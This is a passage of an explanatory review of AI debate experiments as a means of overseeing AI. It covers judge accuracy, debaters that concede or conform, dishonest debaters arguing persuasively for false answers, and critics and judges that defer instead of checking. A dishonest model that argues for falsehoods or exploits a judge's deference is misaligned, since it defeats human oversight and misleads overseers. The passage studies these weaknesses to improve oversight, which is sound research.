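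The last result fits this explanation. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments that the same model had written for and against its belief, without telling it which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence. They were also more likely to attack the opponent. By these measures, the models argued better for positions they rejected, even though they lost more often when defending them.

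Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison holds for AI. A model might also compensate for a weak position by citing more evidence. In either case, an argument's polish would be a bad guide to whether the debater believes it. The ratings came from a single model, whose biases may have affected them.

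When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. In this format, the first speaker may leave a point unrebutted because it had no chance to reply, not because it yielded. Kenton and colleagues could still have found no effect of turn order on accuracy despite such a bias, because the second speaker's advantage could average out if the honest debater speaks second in half the debates.

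Since these questions have no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether a debater's belief in its side helps a judge find the truth. It shows that these models were more persuasive to this judge when they argued for what they believed. A stronger test would use factual questions that the debater gets wrong and a judge whose prior opinion is known.

### Would a willing liar do better?

Developers train most of the models used in these experiments to be honest, which may be why the models lie badly. If so, the truthful side's success may not extend to debates against a model that readily lies. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both acknowledge this limitation.

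There is some evidence for the worry. Michael and colleagues found that judges did worse with skilled human consultants than with weak AI ones, and suspect that honesty training partly explains the AI's weakness. Khan and colleagues had their models write several drafts of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. In consultancy, this improved the arguments for wrong answers more than those for right ones. They suggest that the models gained more from exploring deceptive approaches because honesty training had already made them good at defending correct answers.

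In debate, however, the same selection procedure helped the correct side more. A debater with a better lie faces an opponent who has read the same story and has also become more persuasive, while a consultant faces only a judge's questions. This supports the debate proposal, but the evidence is limited because choosing among drafts can only find the best lie that an honesty-trained model happens to write. Kenton and colleagues also found that the correct side had an advantage with every debater they tried, but the advantage did not grow as clearly with the debater's strength.

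Human debaters offer a better comparison, since nobody trains them with RLHF and Michael and colleagues gave them a reason to try to win with false answers. The judges still usually chose the true answer, so honesty training can't be the only reason truth wins. Michael and colleagues caution that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. They say that ruling this out would require testing debaters who are under much more pressure to win.

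The main reply to the worry is that evidence may favour the true side however willing the other debater is to lie. Khan and colleagues tested this by varying what the judge could see. Accuracy was highest when debaters could only present quotations from the story, lower when they could also argue, and lowest when they could only argue. A liar can quote selectively, but it can't produce a checked quotation that the story doesn't contain. Khan and colleagues admit that without the checking tool, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. The reply is therefore convincing when the answer depends on documents or data the judge can verify, but much weaker when it depends on long chains of reasoning or on expertise that nobody can cite.

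A debater willing to lie would lower the judge's accuracy in two ways, by no longer conceding and by arguing better for the false side. In the invented example from earlier, the honest debater concedes 5 per cent of the time, the dishonest one concedes 30 per cent of the time, and accuracy is 77 per cent. If the dishonest debater stops conceding, accuracy drops to 72 per cent. If its arguments also improve, so that the judge finds the truth in 65 per cent of the debates without a concession instead of 75, accuracy drops to 62 per cent. The better arguments lower accuracy by 10 points, twice as much as the loss of concessions. Prompts that stop a model from conceding, like those Khan and colleagues developed, address only the smaller effect.

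Honesty training probably explains part, but not all, of the truth's advantage in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues propose repeating their study with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to be honest. That would be a much better test than telling a model trained to be honest to lie.

### Assigned or chosen sides

When debaters are assigned opposite sides of a question with two possible answers, one of them always defends the true answer, even if both believe the false one. Assigning sides also stops them from both settling on whichever answer the judge prefers. The drawbacks are that one debater always has to argue for something false, and that a debater's arguments no longer indicate what it believes.

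If both debaters choose which answer to defend, neither has to lie. But copies of one model will tend to choose the same answer, and if Kenton and colleagues' debaters had done so, neither would have argued for the correct answer on roughly one in six text questions without a source. The choices of Carro and colleagues' models also suggest that two debaters that know the judge's opinion may both conform to it, as models conform to a majority, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

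In open debate, one debater chooses its side and the other is assigned the opposite one. Kenton and colleagues compared this with open consultancy, which has no opponent, and found that the consultant was about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones. Open debate is therefore preferable if the aim is to avoid rewarding a model's errors.

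However, no debater in that experiment chose a side. Kenton and colleagues reused debates with assigned sides and picked out the debater whose side matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. That question did not mention a judge to persuade, so the answers were probably more sincere than those Carro and colleagues obtained. A developer who wants debaters to defend their real opinions would do well to ask for the answer before describing the debate. Kenton and colleagues also suggest an experiment in which both debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one.

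Such a version would allow truthful concessions, which a ban on conceding rules out. When a debater admits that its assigned answer is wrong, an experimenter testing the judge against a competent liar loses a trial, but a supervisor who wants to know the answer learns something valuable, provided that the debater didn't concede merely because its opponent insisted. A rule could let debaters concede only if they give a reason that the judge can check, so Alice would have to point to the expedited passport service rather than just accept Bob's word for it. This would not help when both debaters have misread the evidence, and debaters that lose by conceding would still have a reason to avoid it.

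Debate can accommodate smaller agreements more easily. In the version of doubly-efficient debate that Holland and colleagues describe, Bob loses if he disputes an accurate step, so he should agree with steps that are true. Conformity would still be a problem, because Bob would let a false step through if he agreed too readily.

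## How accurately human and model judges decide after debates

A debater that hedges, goes quiet or concedes is a problem for oversight only if the judge then picks the wrong answer. Most experiments on judged debate therefore use questions whose answers the researchers know and measure how often the judge gets them right. Some compare the result with how well the judge does alone, to see whether the debate helped at all. Others compare it with consultancy, where a single debater argues to the judge, to see whether having an opponent helped. Consultancy is probably the easier baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues admit, because half of the consultants defend a wrong answer.

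### The record up to 2024

In the earliest experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue about reading-comprehension questions for judges who had not read the whole text. Each debater had one turn in one experiment and two in the next. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Later experiments had better results, at least when the judge could not see the text.

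| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Text hidden from judge? | After debate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People | People | Not read in full | No significant gain | – |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Yes | 84% | Consultancy 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Yes | 78% | Consultancy 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | Yes | 88% | Alone 60%, consultancy 78% |
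| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Model | Yes | 76% | Alone 48%, consultancy 54% |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Models | Yes (three tasks) | Better than alone | Judge alone |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Models | No (six tasks) | Mixed, at best slightly better than alone | Judge alone |

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on a university debate team, and let the judge decide when to stop. Debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy in judge accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. One reason is that GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74 per cent when it defended the right one, so consultancy was unusually hard to beat.

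The human judges made mistakes that better training might prevent. In about a third of the debates they got wrong, they stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could respond to their final reasoning. They overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38 per cent of the debates they got wrong.

Khan and colleagues got language models to debate well enough to improve the accuracy of both human and model judges. Debate closed more than half of the gap between guessing and the 92.5 per cent scored by a model judge that could read the story. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy.

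### Why a hidden text favours debate

All the clear successes for debate up to 2024 come from settings where the judge could not read the text. Such a judge starts out close to guessing, so almost any useful evidence helps. In 91 per cent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

The debaters also gave the judge checked quotations, which were new to the judge and certain to be genuine. On average, the human debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story, but that was usually enough, since each had a reason to look for passages that hurt the other's case. A consultant has no such reason, and in 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

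When no text is hidden from the judge, the judge already has an answer, and the debate has to improve on it. Kenton and colleagues found small gains or none when the judge was somewhat weaker than the debaters. A much weaker judge may be unable to tell which argument is better, and an equally capable one has less to learn from the debaters. Carro and colleagues cite related work in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that models get little practice at judging debates because developers train and test them mainly on answering questions directly.

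Some real oversight problems resemble the hidden-text experiments. A supervisor who can't read a million lines of code is in much the same position as a judge who can't read the text, though quotations help less when the debaters' advantage is in reasoning rather than access to the text. Even in the hidden-text tasks, judges were no more accurate after a debate than when they were given the text.

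### Judges who already have an opinion

People have strong opinions about many important questions, unlike questions about an invented story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o used reference sources to argue opposite sides of each claim over three rounds, and the judge could question the debaters.

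Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent across 448 consultancies. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and only 4.7 for sceptics, where it could be due to chance (p = 0.2). But debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent and raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3 to 64.3 per cent.

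Having an opponent made judges about half as likely to abandon a correct answer and barely changed how often they corrected a wrong one. Judges abandoned 15 per cent of their initially correct answers after a debate, compared with 31 per cent after a consultancy. They corrected 45 per cent of their wrong answers after a debate and 46 per cent after a consultancy. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had been right, the judge gave up the correct answer half the time.

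Model judges were about as accurate as people. After debates, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69.8 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B's was 70.7 per cent. When GPT-4o's prompt included a human participant's demographic details and beliefs, its accuracy was higher, at 78.5 per cent if the debaters also knew these details and 77.3 per cent if they didn't.

Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that judges with human-like personas could help supervise advanced models. In consultancies, the personas raised GPT-4o's agreement with the people it was imitating from 52.2 to 64.7 per cent. But in debates, agreement was slightly lower with a persona (66.1 per cent) than without one (67.9 per cent), so closer imitation can't explain GPT-4o's higher accuracy there. The debaters were also copies of GPT-4o, and their main advantage over the judge was access to the sources.

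### Debates on facts the judge could know

In a 2026 study separate from their work on debaters' beliefs, Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text, using both human and model judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, taking their turns simultaneously and using at most 100 words per turn. The human judges were not experts, and the model judges generally score lower than Opus 4.5 on benchmarks.

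Each pair of statements, one true and one false, belongs to a broader disagreement. For example, one pair belongs to the question of whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false statement is that the government funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. Human judges answered the broader question first. Carro and colleagues kept the numbers of right and wrong answers roughly equal by removing responses at random where one group was too large.

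To keep the two copies from converging, each debater had to argue consistently from its side's broader claim. The instructions also forbade consultants to concede. Requiring consistency makes the results easier to interpret, but it suppresses some of the yielding that might occur in an ordinary debate. It may also handicap the dishonest debater, which can't limit itself to a small lie. In one debate, the honest side cited Concorde's commercial flights, and its opponent had to maintain that there was no working supersonic aircraft to ban.

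Of the 507 human judgments, 92 came from people who each read one debate and answered the same question before and after it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). Among 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debate group.

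The gain in accuracy is encouraging, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than a coin toss. The debate group also started unusually low, so some of the rise may have come from people who were guessing both times. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, accuracy among the 324 people rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. Fifty-eight people corrected a wrong answer and 25 abandoned a correct one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

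An opposing debater again helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. People who questioned a consultant abandoned 44 per cent of their correct answers and corrected 41 per cent of their wrong ones, compared with 16 and 35 per cent in the three debate groups. Two experiments, on different topics and with different models, thus point to the same benefit.

The people recruited by Carro and colleagues judged far less accurately than the human judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, who were right 88 per cent of the time. Those 21 judges had been trained and screened with a test, and they could rely on verified quotations. Carro's judges each saw a single debate and were not allowed to look anything up.

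After the debate, some participants answered a question about a different statement on the same topic, to test whether what they had learned would transfer. Their accuracy was 58.4 per cent, almost the same as for the debated statement. Carro and colleagues interpret this as a sign of transfer, but the result is not significantly better than guessing.

### Why the model judges gained less

The debates did little or nothing to improve the accuracy of most of the leading models that Carro and colleagues used as judges. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns are calculated from the reported percentages.

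| Judge | Accuracy before → after | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (three groups) | 48.5 → 58.6 | 16% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 6% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 6% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 10% | 18% |

Only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fall of more than 6 points is just short of significance (p = 0.068). The correction rates are rough because each model had only 14 to 30 wrong answers to correct.

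The paper's title contrasts humans, who correct their judgments, with weaker models, which do not. Much of that contrast comes from their different starting accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned a smaller share of its correct answers than people did, but it started with far more of them. If people had started at 85 per cent accuracy and changed their minds at the same rates, they would have ended at about 77 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because people who know more would presumably be harder to mislead. Still, it suggests that debate is most useful to judges who don't know the answer, and that judges who are usually right should perhaps be slower to change their minds.

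Much smaller models were poor judges. Accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent for Gemma-3-4B. It also fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, though those two declines could be due to chance. Llama judged 83.3 per cent of debates correctly when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. Gemma showed a similar bias. Such a judge responds largely to the order of the arguments, so even a perfect honest debater would lose many of the debates it judges.

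Because the leading models could already answer most of the questions, Carro and colleagues also assigned them false beliefs in their prompts. Debate made some of these judges more accurate and others less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. People who began with the wrong broader belief improved from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent. The comparison with people is weak because the prompt told the models both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if they read strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

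### When several judges decide together

Using more than one judge might help. After the fact, Carro and colleagues sorted human judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took a majority vote in each. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result for human judges in the study. Weighted voting got only two more groups right after the debate than majority voting did, so this is little evidence that weighting helps.

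A majority vote among judges improves accuracy only if the debate has made the typical judge right more than half the time. If three people are each right 58.6 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 63 per cent of the time, close to what the groups achieved. If they are each right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 43 per cent of the time.

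Human judges did not become more accurate when they discussed the debate after reading it. Groups of two to four talked for several minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, though they became more confident.

Carro and colleagues had model judges discuss debates with each other, which allowed conformity to affect their judgments. Each panel had three or seven judges. Each judge was given either the true or the false broader belief, and one side always had one more judge than the other. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels used five different models, and their judges also had demographic personas. The judges read the debate, answered individually and then exchanged arguments over three rounds.

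In uniform panels of three, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for judges in the majority. When panels had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent. For panels that did not have to agree, the next table separates minority judges with the true belief from those with the false one.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who accepted the correct answer |
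|---|---|---|
| Uniform, three judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, seven judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, three judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, seven judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct judges switched to a wrong answer more often than incorrect judges switched to the right one, even though the correct judges in panels of three had been slightly more confident. In diverse panels, the incorrect judges switched more often. This contrast is striking because debate relies on truth being easier to defend, but the evidence for it is uneven. The gap in uniform panels of three could easily be chance (p = 0.55 after correction for multiple tests), and the reversal in diverse panels is statistically significant only with seven judges.

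Carro and colleagues offer two explanations for the results in the uniform panels. False views may have been more persuasive, or the judges may have committed more strongly to the false beliefs in their prompts. The second explanation could also account for the reversal. False beliefs took hold least firmly in the diverse panels, so incorrect judges there may have been easier to correct regardless of who was arguing with them. The experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of the personas.

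Discussion had modest effects on accuracy. It raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. In uniform panels of seven, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which may be chance. Requiring uniform panels of three to agree lowered accuracy significantly, from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, but Carro and colleagues counted the 4.1 per cent of panels that never agreed as wrong, which could account for most of the difference. For now, it seems safer to collect model judges' votes before they see each other's opinions, because these experiments show no reliable benefit from discussion among copies of one model.

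### What the judge's accuracy doesn't reveal

An accuracy figure averages over debates in which the honest debater argued well, argued badly or conceded. When GPT-4 debated before the human judges of Michael and colleagues, for example, the judges were right 78 per cent of the time. If a judge rules against a lone conceding debater 90 per cent of the time, as assumed earlier, the formula for concessions shows that very different debates would produce that figure.

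| Honest debater concedes | Dishonest debater concedes | Judge right when neither concedes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 78% | 78% |
| 15% | 15% | 89% | 78% |
| 5% | 40% | 75% | 78% |

Preventing concessions would raise accuracy by 11 points if the second row were true, but lower it by 3 points if the third were true, because most of the concessions in that row came from the side that was wrong. The 78 per cent figure alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to prevent concessions.

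The error analysis by Michael and colleagues comes closest to measuring yielding. They read every human debate that the judge got wrong and found that the honest debater had not responded to its opponent in 21 per cent of them. That is about 3 per cent of all the human debates, roughly the same share as for model debaters in the error analysis by Khan and colleagues. But a debater can fail to respond for many reasons. Michael and colleagues also did not look for this fault in debates that the judge got right, so its true frequency may be higher.

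Judges also rated how well the debaters engaged with each other's arguments on a scale from 1 to 5. Human debaters averaged 2.5 and GPT-4 only 1.6. GPT-4's low rating could mean that it tended to yield, but it also repeated itself a lot. In its debates, 35 per cent of the quoted material had already appeared, against 3 per cent in debates between people. A model that repeats the same passage instead of responding to its opponent would get a low rating even if it never agreed with anything.

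None of these experiments appears to have varied how often debaters concede. Researchers could insert a concession from either the honest or the dishonest side into a random share of debates, then compare the verdicts with those in unaltered debates. This would show how much weight judges give to a concession, which is an assumption in the formula. Counting the concessions that debaters make unprompted would take less work, since Michael and colleagues have released their debates, but GPT-4's rate would be weak evidence of how often newer models, or models trained to win, concede.

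## Judges that defer to a debater's confidence or disagreement

A judge sitting alone can still conform to the debaters, even though it has no panel to conform to, as some of Carro and colleagues' judges had. Suppose Alice, who is defending Alaska, admits that the passport might arrive in time for Bali. The judge can check her admission against the evidence about passports, or it can defer to her, reasoning that no debater would concede such a point unless she had to, and rule for Bali.

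A judge has some reason to defer, because it knows less than the debaters by design and can usually learn something from what they dispute or concede. But if it defers, its verdict depends on how readily each debater gives way. The chance r that a deferring judge rules against a lone conceding debater is as high when the concession is mistaken as when it is justified. A judge that checks concessions should be able to tell some of the mistaken ones from the justified ones.

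### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a second opinion helps a weak judge and examined how the judge used it. One model, the proposer, answered a question. Another instance of the same model, the critic, read the answer and chose to agree or disagree. Neither could change position after that. Both then argued over two rounds, writing simultaneously, and a weaker judge from the same model family labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The baseline was an open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

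In this setup, both participants can win if the answer is right and the critic agrees, whereas the original proposal was a zero-sum game. The instructions for the programming tasks called the exchange a collaborative review. The judge could also see the whole problem, so the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and producing exactly the right output grid. Working alone, the debater models solved 61 to 74 per cent of their tasks, and the judge models solved 13 to 65 per cent.

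Elasky and colleagues score the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. For the label "correct", precision is the share of answers given that label that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are given it. If 75 per cent of answers are correct, a judge that approves every answer is 75 per cent accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43 because its F1 for "incorrect" is zero.

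The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points (hundredths), then plain error rates in per cent. The critic's error rate is the sum of the two kinds of error Elasky and colleagues report. The number of tasks varies slightly between columns.

| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate | Critic's errors | Judge's errors, answer only | After consultancy | With critic's opening only | After full debate |
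|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 9.1 | 24.2 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 21.9 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 10.7 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 11.3 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 20.3 | 16.7 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 22.4 |

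Debate clearly beat consultancy in three of the five pairings. In the other two, the difference could easily be due to chance, although the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points. Judges that use both labels tend to score higher on macro-F1, so a judge could raise its score somewhat just by approving less often. This can't fully explain the gains, because plain error rates also fell by 7 to 11 points in the three successful pairings. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. That would be the more valuable kind of improvement if the verdicts served as training rewards, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it.

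The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends partly on instructing the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. Without those instructions, the judge's performance improved after consultancy but stayed about the same after debate, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this lower figure more reliable. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler instructions.

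### Better critics and judges that check

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to verify the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The error rates fit the condition on the critic. In the three successful pairings, the critic made far fewer mistakes than the judge made when shown only the answer. In the other two, the gpt-oss critic made more mistakes than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic made about as many. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for success.

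When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge of debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B with a stronger one, Qwen3.5-122B itself, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Debate scores hardly changed, but consultancy scores rose because the stronger judge needed less help.

To see whether judges verified anything, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read their written reasons and answer a questionnaire, including whether the judge had done its own derivation. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in 78 to 100 per cent of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31 per cent after debate, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67 and 53 per cent. When the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening, the rates fell further, to 16 per cent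 for gpt-oss and 25 per cent for Qwen. Adding a critic seems to have made these two judges less likely to do their own checking.

These rates are approximate because each is based on 51 to 89 verdicts, no person verified the reviewer's ratings, and a judge can describe a check that it did badly. But the drop in the gpt-oss judge's checking is too large for sampling error to explain.

In one programming problem, the judge caught an error by checking the critic's objection. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes so that the sizes of its subtrees add up to a requested total. The proposer's program accepted some totals that no tree of that size can have. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked and approved the program. When a critic objected that the program's lower limit was too low, the judge worked out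 that a tree with three nodes has a total of at least 5, saw that the program would accept 3, and rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic identified that input in its last speech but misstated what the program would print. The judge responded with a table that wrongly showed the program treating zero as a special case, and approved the answer with 99 per cent confidence. Elasky and colleagues present this as a judge treating an objection as testimony. It looks at least as much like a failed check, since the judge relied on a nonexistent line of code to reject the critic's claim.

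### Why a good score doesn't prove that the judge checked

In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after debate was within 3 points of the critic's own. Elasky and colleagues take this to mean that the judges imported the critic's knowledge, but a judge that simply copied the critic's agreement or disagreement would score the same as the critic. When the judge was replaced, the score after a full debate stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 with either judge and either set of instructions, as one would expect if the critic largely determined the verdict.

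The judges' written reasons suggest that they did more than copy. But a judge can work through a critic's argument carefully and still nearly always agree with it, perhaps because the judge follows the steps the critic laid out. Elasky and colleagues found a similar pattern with proposers. In at least 89 per cent of cases where a judge approved a wrong puzzle answer, it had accepted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it instead of testing the rule.

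The difference between checking and copying would matter if the critic got worse. Suppose, in an invented example, that a judge working alone rejects 50 of 100 wrong answers, and a critic objects to 75 of them. A judge that copies the critic rejects 75. If the critic becomes more agreeable and objects to only 40, the copying judge rejects 40, fewer than it would alone. A judge that checks for itself should still reject most of the 50 it can catch without help. Both kinds of judge score well while the critic is good, so a high score doesn't show whether a judge would do badly with a worse critic.

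The conditions are also hard to separate because they held together in three pairings and failed together in two. Elasky and colleagues call the pattern a hypothesis that their experiments support, and warn that general ability may explain part of it. Testing a careful judge with a poor critic, or a judge that copies a good critic, would help settle the question. The researchers recommend that developers measure both the critic's advantage and the judge's checking on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on debate.

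### Does yielding in later rounds matter?

Removing the speeches after the critic's opening had no measurable effect on the judges' macro-F1 in the successful pairings. The judges gave the same verdict with and without those speeches on 94 to 99 per cent of tasks. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a single independent critique gives most of the benefit with less computation.

The later speeches hardly affected the verdict, but this is only limited reassurance that a debater could weaken in them through conformity without changing the outcome. The critics in this experiment could not change their stance, so the later rounds contained no formal concessions. The judges may have ignored the speeches because both sides repeated themselves, and an unexpected admission might still have swayed them. The result also comes from short, self-contained problems. In the prime-counting game, where each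 round narrows the dispute to a smaller range, the opening speeches resolve almost none of it.

Adding the later speeches had more effect on the smallest Qwen judge, moving 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to approval and only 28 the other way. The judge wrongly rejected fewer answers (7.5 per cent of tasks instead of 11.4) but wrongly approved more (14.9 instead of 11.1), so its overall accuracy barely changed. It seems to have become more favourable to the proposer as the exchange went on, largely regardless of whether the answer was right, which would reward a proposer for persistence.

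A critic can also yield at the start, when it decides whether to agree. According to the reported error rates, critics endorsed 22 to 53 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, depending on the pairing, and objected to 1 to 16 per cent of the correct ones. Not all of these endorsements are conformity, because a critic may fail to find the flaw. But the reviewer found that in 85 to 100 per cent of the mistaken endorsements it read, the critic had accepted the proposer's way of setting up the problem. Asking the critic to solve the problem before it sees the proposer's answer would show how often it gives up a correct answer of its own.

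If a critic endorses a wrong answer, a judge that defers is worse off than if the critic had said nothing, because the endorsement looks like independent confirmation. A judge that checks can make up for a critic that yields, as happened on one ARC puzzle. The proposer's grid was wrong in 165 cells. The critic objected that it contained a second copy of the input, then abandoned the objection. The Opus 4.5 judge tested the abandoned objection against all five training examples and rejected the answer. In the consultancy on the same puzzle, the judge had approved a wrong answer after checking only what the consultant had pointed out.

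Some critics had the opposite fault and persisted in mistaken objections after the proposer had answered them. One misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, and repeated the objection after the proposer quoted the row back. Another skipped a step when tracing a correct program, and insisted on the result it got after the proposer pointed out the omission. A judge that treats continued disagreement as evidence that an objection has merit would side with both critics, even though it could refute them by reading the row or repeating the trace.

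A judge can also make mistakes when it checks the debaters' answers itself. In another programming task, both debaters correctly agreed that the program worked, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled them because of a bug it had invented. The line directly above the supposed bug prevented it from occurring. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the instruction to build an independent test encouraged this mistake. Telling a judge never to trust an agreement may therefore replace one kind of error with another.

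### A calm truth against a confident falsehood

A judge can also defer to how certain a debater sounds. Confidence would be a poor guide in judged debate, since debaters on both sides became more confident in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) compared calm true answers with confident false ones, using questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions. One model explained the correct answer neutrally, under instructions not to use persuasive techniques. Another defended a wrong answer forcefully and emotionally and was not allowed to express doubt. Each wrote once, without a chance to reply. A judge then read both answers in random order, picked one and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5.

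Agarwal and Khanna used five open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and filled all three roles with the same model or models from the same family. They varied the word limit from 30 to 300.

Their basic measure, the persuasion override rate, is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. A second version gives more weight to confident mistakes:

confidence-weighted rate = (sum of confidence over wrong verdicts) ÷ (sum of confidence over all verdicts)

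Agarwal and Khanna weight each verdict by a confidence score, which is the product of two numbers. The first is the judge's own confidence rating divided by 5. The second is a probability between 0.5 and 1. To get it, they add each of the two possible verdicts to the end of the judge's prompt, compare the probabilities the model assigns to them, and take the higher one. In their example, the judge wrongly decides that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill someone it hit, and rates its confidence at 4 out of 5. The higher probability is 0.92, so the verdict has a weight of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

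If a judge gets three questions out of ten wrong and is equally confident about all ten, its error rate and its confidence-weighted error rate are both 30 per cent. If its confidence is 0.736 when it is wrong and 0.5 when it is right, the weighted rate rises to 39 per cent, so the weighted rate can differ from the share of questions on which the false answer won. As defined, the measure also uses the higher probability even if it belongs to the verdict the judge did not give, so it can record high confidence when the verdict and the probabilities conflict.

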